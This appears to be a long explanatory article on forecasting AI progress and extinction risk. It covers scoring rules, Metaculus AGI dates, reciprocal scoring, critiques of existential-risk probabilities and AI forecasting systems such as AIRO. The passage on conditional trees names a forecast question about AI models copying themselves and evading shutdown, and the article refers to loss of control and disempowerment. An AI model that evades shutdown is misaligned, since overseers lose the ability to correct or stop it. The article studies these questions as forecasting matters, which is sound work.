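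$$S_i = C + E_i$$

If these parts are independent and follow the same distribution, symmetric around zero, all *n* results beat their median forecasts only when −*C* is smaller than every *Eᵢ*. These are *n* + 1 numbers from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest, so

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ results beat the forecast}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For four benchmarks, this is 1 in 5. With independent surprises, it would be 1 in 16.

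Forecasts missed in opposite directions on SWE-bench and Cybench, so the errors don't all have the same cause. But misses from different surveys aren't fully independent evidence, because AI progress sped up after 2024 and this affected forecasts from the tournament, the AI Impacts survey and the panel. Even revenue isn't fully independent, since better models attract more customers. There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated recent progress, but much weaker evidence that they will underestimate progress over the next five years, because the past misses are closer to one surprise than to a dozen separate ones.

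### Metaculus's record and its AGI dates

Metaculus has more resolved AI questions than a single survey. It studied its record on them in 2023, after a critic claimed that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were "near chance". Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on these questions and argued that this was clearly better than chance.

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the forecasts were better than a coin flip. A more demanding baseline is a forecaster who knows only the share *q* of questions that resolve "yes" and answers *q* every time. This forecaster scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 if 40% resolve "yes" but about 0.21 if 29% do. A score of 0.207 could therefore be good or mediocre, depending on the questions. Metaculus says its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

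It also found that users did better on questions about numbers and dates. The score for these, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to a whole curve. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most *x*, and the answer turns out to be *y*, the score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

The term **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the penalties for forecasts on the question "will the answer be at most *x*?" over every possible *x*. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.

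Some recent questions have resolved with little AI progress. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many problems an index of unsolved problems would list as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters gave a 29.3% chance to two problems and 8.1% to more than two, which leaves about 63% for one or fewer, the correct answer.

The platform's most quoted forecasts, of when AGI will arrive, haven't resolved, but they have changed a lot. In 2020 its users expected AGI in about 50 years. By 2025 they expected it in about five, and Sarma and colleagues note that this holds even for definitions that include robotics.

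Since then the forecast dates have moved later. For "weakly general AI", the median was April 2027 in August 2025 and August 2028 in July 2026. For the harder "first general AI system", the median moved from about the middle of 2030 in early 2025 to October 2032. This is surprising because AI test scores were exceeding most forecasts over the same period. The shift may be partly because either question stays open as long as even one of its tests has not been attempted.

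### When is a revision a mistake?

Critics treat large changes in a forecast as proof that it was worthless, and supporters treat them as proof that forecasters respond to evidence. There is a way to tell the difference, at least in principle. A good forecaster can't predict the direction in which they will revise a probability on average, because if they expected to raise it next month, they should raise it now. If *p*ₜ is the forecast at time *t*,

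$$p_t = E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t\,]$$

This allows big revisions. It rules out revisions that the forecaster could have seen coming.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, and a median date can move predictably without breaking it. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. The median is then always between six and seven years away, so every year without AGI moves it a year later. The probability that AGI arrives by a date two years from now is 19%. In a year, that probability will be 100% if AGI has arrived, which has a 10% chance, and 10% if it hasn't, which has a 90% chance. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, the same as today.

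Much of the recent delay on Metaculus could be of this kind. Over 11 months, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. If the chance of a qualifying system appearing were the same every year, 11 months without one would alone have moved the date 11 months later. The median went from 20 months after the day of the forecast to 25, a small change for a forecast that was once 50 years away.

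The earlier fall from 50 years to five is too large to explain by the passing of time, which pushes dates in the other direction. It could still be good updating. With a constant yearly chance and a median of 50 years, AGI has a 13% chance of arriving within ten years:

$$1 - 0.5^{10/50} \approx 13\%$$

By 2025, forecasters had raised their estimate of the chance of AGI by about 2030 to roughly 50%. A good forecaster who says 13% should expect their later forecasts to average 13%, so they have at most a 26% chance of ever reaching 50%. A rise like this is therefore, on its own, only mild evidence that they were bad forecasters.

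A long run of small revisions in the same direction would be more suspicious, because after the first few, somebody could have predicted the rest. The usual test is to take many questions and check whether each revision predicts the next:

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = a + b\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) + \text{error}$$

Good updating requires both *a* and *b* to be zero. A positive *b* means forecasters react too slowly to news and have to keep moving in the same direction, while a negative *b* means they overreact and then move back. One question about AGI is far too little data for this test, and medians are the wrong input. But anyone who had extended the movement of the Metaculus dates in 2025 would have wrongly predicted still earlier dates.

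The AI Impacts survey results look more like slow updating, because the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier in both of the last two rounds. But those are only two revisions, and different researchers answered each time.

A crowd's average forecast can also lag behind the news even when every user updates correctly on their next visit. Suppose news justifies raising a probability from 10% to 20%, and a different fifth of the users visit the site and update each month. The average then rises by two percentage points a month until it reaches 20%, so after the first month anybody can predict the next four revisions. Metaculus reduces this lag by giving more weight to recent forecasts.

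### Faster AI and the risk of extinction

If forecasters underestimated what AI could do, it is tempting to conclude that they also underestimated the chance that it kills everyone. That requires a further step. Leaving aside disasters that need no powerful AI, the risk is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{extinction from AI}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

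Benchmark results bear mainly on whether powerful AI will be developed. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project had already put the chance of that happening by 2100 at 90%, and still gave an existential catastrophe from AI only a 0.12% chance. If they raised the 90% to 100% but didn't change their estimate of the risk once powerful AI exists, the 0.12% would rise only to about 0.13%. To reach the concerned group's 20%, they would have to change their minds about what powerful AI would do.

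The risk from AI can also be higher if it arrives earlier, because there is less time to make it safe. In the tournament, AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 doubled when they assumed AGI by 2070, and superforecasters' estimate rose to about 2.6 times its original value. These answers suggest that people in both groups who now expect AGI much sooner should probably raise their estimates of the risk, but only by a factor of two or three.

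Underestimating a dangerous ability is more relevant to existential risk than underestimating a mathematics score. The AI Digest forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many of them had argued that AI wouldn't invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they didn't expect it to give non-experts meaningful help with existing ones. This error is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics. How much to raise it depends on how often such help would lead to an attack and how many people would survive one, and the 2025 survey covered neither.

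The same caution applies to forecasts that were too high. AI has had little effect on GDP so far, but an extinction forecast doesn't depend on steady economic growth beforehand. Someone who expects a sudden loss of control over a future system has not yet been proved wrong.

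## Can a probability of extinction be checked?

Researchers can check forecasts of test scores and company revenue against what happened, but they can't check a forecast of human extinction in the same way. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast or pay out on a bet. Extinction can also happen only once, and it takes hundreds of cases to tell one small probability from another.

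### Bets that nobody can collect

A market could offer a contract that pays one dollar if humans are extinct by 2100. Even a trader who is sure of extinction has no reason to buy it, because she will never receive the dollar. The seller keeps what she paid in every future where money is still useful. Demand for the contract therefore disappears, whatever traders believe about extinction.

Points have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is *q* and answers *p*. A website can record her Brier penalty only if humanity survives, so the penalty she should expect it to record is

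$$(1-q)\,p^2$$

Her expected penalty is smallest at *p* = 0 for any *q* below 100%, so she does best by answering 0% even if she thinks extinction is likely. The logarithmic score doesn't fix this. Its penalty is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, but nobody could impose that penalty after an extinction. Metaculus users give answers above zero to its extinction question, so many of them must care about something other than points.

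Long-dated markets also tie up money, which can keep a price too high. If "yes" costs 5 cents, someone who is sure that humanity will survive can buy "no" for 95 cents and collect a dollar in 2100. She doesn't, because the return is about 0.07% a year, less than a savings account usually pays. Because pessimists won't buy "yes" and optimists won't buy "no", the price is very weak evidence of what either group believes.

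One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the money before any catastrophe, and Caplan can collect if none happens. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and a borrower might accept those terms without expecting the world to end.

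### One event, very little evidence

Survival does count as evidence, but it is weak. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If AI hasn't wiped out humanity by then, the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to that outcome is

$$\frac{1-0.0038}{1-0.03} \approx 1.03$$

A reader who had found the two groups equally credible should then give the superforecasters' view a 50.7% chance of being the better one. Larger disagreements also take a long time to settle. If one person puts the risk at 10% per decade and another at 1%, it would take 32 decades of survival to favour the second estimate by 20 to 1.

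### How many rare events does a test need?

The alternative is to test people on many rare events that aren't extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and a critic thinks the true chance is 3%. They agree to reject the forecasts if at least seven of the events happen. The probability of that result is

$$P(X \ge 7) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{300}{k} p^k (1-p)^{300-k}$$

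About three events should happen if the forecaster is right, and about nine if the critic is right. The test wrongly rejects the forecasts about 3% of the time in the first case and catches the error just under 80% of the time in the second. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% with similar reliability takes about 3,000 questions. The tournament had only 172 short-range questions, and related AI questions aren't independent.

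Ordinary scoring rules also barely penalize errors of this size. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 5% adds 0.0016 to the Brier penalty on average, about a sixth of what a forecast of 60% adds for a fair coin flip.

| Answer when the true chance is 1% | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
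| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

The Brier score gives an especially light penalty to people who dismiss a real danger. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes. After a catastrophe, this score can be used only if there are survivors to apply it.

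It is also unclear whether people can express such small probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit them (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters could practise in simulated worlds on events with a chance below 1%. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times, so they could check whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 0.1%, at least inside the simulation.

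### The case against using the numbers in policy

These problems are part of a broader argument by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by offering a judgement backed by a good track record, and they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI. They conclude that a government shouldn't base policy on these numbers, because it owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they added that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

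Narayanan and Kapoor compare the past cases available for AI with those available to a car insurer. An insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it picks. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can learn from these whether a company will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

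The usual reply is that forecasters can always choose some comparison. Philip Tetlock's example, which the essay quotes, is a Greek exit from the euro. No country had left the euro, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus and was one of the researchers on the 2022 tournament, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the principle and call the lack of a comparison "a matter of degree". But the degree matters a lot here, because the sceptics' and the concerned group's base rates in the 2023 project suggest risks that differ by a factor of hundreds.

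A good theory makes it possible to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less certain than the asteroid theory, and it doesn't address loss of control.

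A doctoral researcher commenting on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter proposes probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to break an accident down into steps. This lets people argue about one assumption at a time, but it doesn't supply the probability of each step. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project could each break the problem down sensibly and still reach estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

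A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out another difference between AI and asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact if nobody intervenes, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that. A forecast of extinction from AI therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. A warning may have been right even if people survive because they acted on it.

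### A trillion forecasts, or a hundred thousand

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the relevant skill can't be measured, because nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event. G does too, but never answers below 1%. The two forecasters answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They would need about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

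Those huge numbers arise mainly because F and G answer *different* questions, so luck on ordinary events swamps the tiny difference between them. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. Call that floor *ε*. G's Brier score is then worse by *ε*³/3 per question on average, and the variance of the difference is about *ε*⁴/3. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence is

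$$n \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{\varepsilon^4/3}{(\varepsilon^3/3)^2} = \frac{3 \times 1.645^2}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 81{,}000$$

The logarithmic score needs about 108,000 questions. Only about one in a hundred of them matters, so a test using only events with a probability below 1% would need around a thousand, which is a lot of work but possible. The essay's other objection is harder to answer, because someone who passed such a test on floods and coups might still know nothing about superintelligent AI.

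Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because scoring rules don't penalize exaggeration. But under the Brier score, someone who answers 0% when the true chance is 1% is penalized even less than someone who answers 5%. They also argue that the infinite penalty in the logarithmic score gives an uncertain forecaster a reason to choose the top of her range. A footnote to the essay corrects this, since the best answer is the mean of the probabilities she considers plausible, weighted by how plausible she finds each. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, she should say 2.8%, which is well above the median of those values but is the right probability given what she believes.

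### Can a government do without a number?

The most common reply to the conclusion is that governments have to judge the risk anyway. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that hearings and workshops on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, though speakers rarely say how large they think it is. Writing the number down lets others see where they disagree. Hickman adds that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions.

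The essay itself contains judgements of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which requires comparing the risk under two policies. They also say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a level they would call techno-optimist, which would be about 0.015%. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original post at AI Snake Oil, replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could be high too, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to work in that case.

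They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a view about government rather than forecasting, and someone who thinks that AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it would put the burden on the companies.

Precision matters only near the level of risk at which a decision would change, as the commenter on Marcus's newsletter also argued. If a safety measure is worth its cost at any risk above 0.01%, a government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. But if the measure is worth its cost only above 1%, the decision depends on which number is right, and nobody can show a sceptic which one is.

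Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore shows that no particular percentage should be treated as a measured risk. It doesn't show that the risk is low, or that officials can avoid making a judgement about it. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

### Paying people to predict each other

When organisers can't score forecasts against the outcome, they can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other accurate forecasters will say. The 2022 tournament used it for dates after 2030. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose splitting people with strong records into two independent teams and rewarding each person for how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work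 because, if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

Forecasters could also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they get the prize only if all three give the same answer. Once they agree on any of these, nobody can gain by switching alone. The two easier answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and if everyone who does it expects to reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for extinction by AI, since the tournament's experts and superforecasters remained far apart after months of work.

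A forecaster may also ignore private information, such as an obscure article, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Conformity is a more serious risk. In the paper's formal model, each forecaster gives weight *α* to being right and *π* to matching the others, and has only private evidence. Honest reporting is then her best strategy. This changes if everyone has also seen a published estimate, a situation that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed in 2002. Suppose the published estimate is as reliable as her own evidence. An honest forecaster would give each half the weight, but under reciprocal scoring the weight on her own evidence falls to

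$$w = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + \pi}$$

If matching the others matters four times as much to her as being right, *w* is one sixth. Larger prizes then make forecasts cluster more closely around the published number, even if nobody has learned anything new.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection without the algebra. The medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so participants in the next one can start from them and make small adjustments. Karger and colleagues themselves called it critical in their 2022 report that teams cannot know each other's prior beliefs. They also accept that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared misconception.

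The main experiment on reciprocal scoring had encouraging results, though on much easier questions. In June 2021, 1,284 paid online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and a second, the reciprocal group, for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third was told that its prizes would be drawn at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. On a second measure, which covered each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

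The result suggests that predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting the facts. Looking up today's oil price can improve a forecast of next month's, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort brings people closer to the truth about extinction, because there is so little evidence to find.

In the 2022 tournament, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the best fifth of each group with the whole group:

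| Median forecast of extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Whole group | Best fifth at reciprocal scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict others well also predict the world well, this is a reason to prefer the lower figures. But the best fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters were also better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's views, since they are a fairly small group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

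### Later opinions and nearer events

Intersubjective resolution settles a question by what a group of people says later. An organiser could ask forecasters today what chance of extinction an expert panel will give in 2035, and score their answers that year. The later panel should know more than anyone does now. But forecasters would be scored on how well they predicted the panel's opinion, so if the panel is badly wrong, those who predicted its mistake will score best. Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for a forecast of the event itself, as happened with the panel question about rapid AI progress.

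Nearer events can at least provide evidence about the risk of a later catastrophe. Karger and colleagues propose a "conditional tree", in which early events change the probability of later ones. In their made-up example, AI has a 50% chance of becoming strong at software engineering by 2030. If it does, the chance that world output grows by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% instead of 10%. Combining the branches gives a 13.4% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 1.4% if it doesn't.

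To compare possible questions, they calculate an "evidence ratio". Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{ER} = \frac{|\text{mean risk if yes} - \text{mean risk if no}|}{\text{average standard deviation of the estimates within each branch}}$$

A good question has a high ratio because its answer changes the average estimate a lot and leaves people in closer agreement. The best question from the 2023 project, on whether AI models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, has a low ratio for Blake and Yael, the project's typical sceptic and typical concerned participant. Their average risk estimate is 15.4% if the answer is yes and 9.8% if it is no. The standard deviation of their estimates, averaged across the two answers, is 12.4 points, so the ratio is only 0.45. They would still disagree with each other by far more than either answer would change their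 average.

A near-term event also can't confirm the whole tree. If AI passes the software test in 2030, we will know which branch the world is on, but the 13.4% attached to that branch will still be a judgement. Karger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how quickly the predictive links between near and distant events fade.

### From small harms to large ones

Another substitute is to count smaller disasters, which happen more often. Harford mentions this as an advantage of the project that uses AI models as forecasters, because people can observe losses of money or a thousand lives and may learn something from them about larger risks.

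The extrapolation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose the yearly rate of AI disasters that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, a pattern that fits several kinds of disaster fairly well. If a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths happens once a decade, the yearly rate of disasters with at least 800 million deaths is

$$0.1 \times 800{,}000^{-a}$$

This is about 1 in 9,000 if *a* = 0.5 and 1 in 8 million if *a* = 1. There haven't been enough disasters to estimate *a* accurately.

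The blogger titotal makes this objection and a deeper one in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend in deaths from AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, but a fatal error by a medical chatbot may have very little in common with a loss of control over a superhuman system. Counts of smaller harms can still test forecasts of misuse and accidents, where the causes of small and large disasters are more likely to overlap.

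### Does forecasting skill last for decades?

All of these substitutes are more convincing if people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. One way to test this is to score old predictions. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a good forecast from 1980, which had the world's population rising from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion. But many old forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy adds that the data needed to check even a precise one may be unreliable or no longer exist.

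Tetlock and colleagues have better evidence, from forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The average Brier scores over all three periods were:

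| Subject | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters and better than a rule based on the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. Their alarms were also more reliable. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The border specialists did no better than non-specialists, and as the forecast period got longer, errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on proliferation.

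This shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period. Specialists in nuclear proliferation could also study several countries that had built weapons and others that had tried and stopped, while specialists in extinction by AI have no such history to study.

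In 1997 the same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the closest the study comes to an extinction question, because it concerns a disaster that had not happened since 1945:

| Average forecast | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

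Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so that record doesn't help in choosing between them.

The specialists' lead also depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score on this question would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the same forecasts would have made the specialists look worse.

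## Can AI models replace the human crowd?

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch, a startup that builds AI forecasters, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price, an organisation can ask about dozens of disasters and deadlines, and ask again whenever the news changes. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the source of the AI models' forecasts in Tim Harford's column.

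### Four models and a median

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of AI ability, with only one allowed from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

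Each model estimates the chance of a global catastrophe, the chance of one with AI as the proximate cause, and the chance that AI leads to human disempowerment. The deadlines run from six months ahead to 2100. AIRO also covers the cumulative harm from smaller incidents, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. Deaths, illness and economic damage can all count towards the thresholds for cumulative harm, so $220 billion in damage with no deaths would reach the same threshold as 100,000 deaths.

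The headline figures are the unweighted medians of the four forecasts. On 10 September they were:

| Deadline | Global catastrophe caused by AI | Global catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The institute's human experts had answered similar questions in May and June, and put the risk from AI at 2% by 2050 and the risk from any cause at 4.2%. That leaves roughly 2.2% for everything except AI, compared with 2.5% for the models, so almost all of the disagreement between the models and the experts is about AI.

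The models' forecasts also varied, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts must add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%, which leaves Opus 5 alone at the low end. Replacing Astra with another model that forecast 1.5% would lower the median to between 3% and 3.75%, without any news about AI.

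Some change of this kind may already have happened. In the *Financial Times* on 23 September, Harford gave the AI figure for 2050 as less than 5%, but his figure for any cause was still 8.5%. The fall in the AI figure could be due to news, a new line-up or random variation between runs, and the median alone doesn't show which.

AIRO also links the risk to AI progress. Each model forecasts the top ECI score six months ahead (the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176), then forecasts the risk again assuming higher and lower scores. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave AI a 25% chance of beating, the ensemble's forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

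Readers can check whether such forecasts are consistent. Scores above and below the median are equally likely, so the risk in the two cases must average out to the original forecast:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{high}} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{low}}$$

If a high score multiplies the risk by 1.42, a low score has to multiply it by about 0.58.

### Level with superforecasters on what?

The institute bases its case for trusting AIRO largely on ForecastBench, its own test of AI forecasters. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives two examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

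In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

"Parity" here means that the institute couldn't reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy. The *p*-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A fairly small difference in accuracy could still exist.

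The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered newer questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, explains how the institute compares them on market questions. The institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's Brier score on the same questions. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's system leads the market by 0.022 on its own questions, but the uncertainty in either lead is several times larger than the 0.005 difference between them.

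Good Judgment sells human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their method. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get several attempts against one human baseline. With enough attempts, one system will look better than it is. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

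The other widely reported result comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. One question asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and another asked for the price of Brent crude oil. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

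Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with one of the AI companies that competed. In a more controlled comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

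These results are good evidence that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as very good human ones on questions that resolve within months. However, most of the results come from specialised systems, while AIRO uses general models chosen for their overall ability rather than their forecasting record. The blogger Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind specialised ones, so this is a smaller problem than the difference between those questions and AIRO's.

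### Conditional and causal forecasts

AIRO's forecasts for higher and lower ECI scores are conditional. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. They were working on a new test. Until the results are available, AIRO's factor of 1.42 has weaker support than its unconditional forecasts.

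Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a government what effect a policy would have. The institute's white paper on AIRO includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, which readers could easily take as estimates of the policies' effects. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 20% chance of happening. Without a strict safety law, the risk of a later catastrophe is 5% after an accident and 1% otherwise, and the law would halve both risks. Parliament has an 80% chance of passing the law after an accident but only a 10% chance without one. Accurate forecasts would then put the risk of catastrophe at about 1.8% if the law passes and 1.2% if it doesn't, even though the law reduces the risk, because it is much more likely to pass after an accident.

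| | Law | No law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after an accident | 2.5% | 5% |
| Risk without an accident | 0.5% | 1% |
| Conditional forecast | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The correct conditional forecast is higher with the law than without it, even though the law halves the risk, because an accident happens in two thirds of the futures with the law and only about one in twenty of those without it. A causal forecast has to hold the chance of an accident fixed at 20%, which gives a risk of 0.9% with the law and 1.8% without it.

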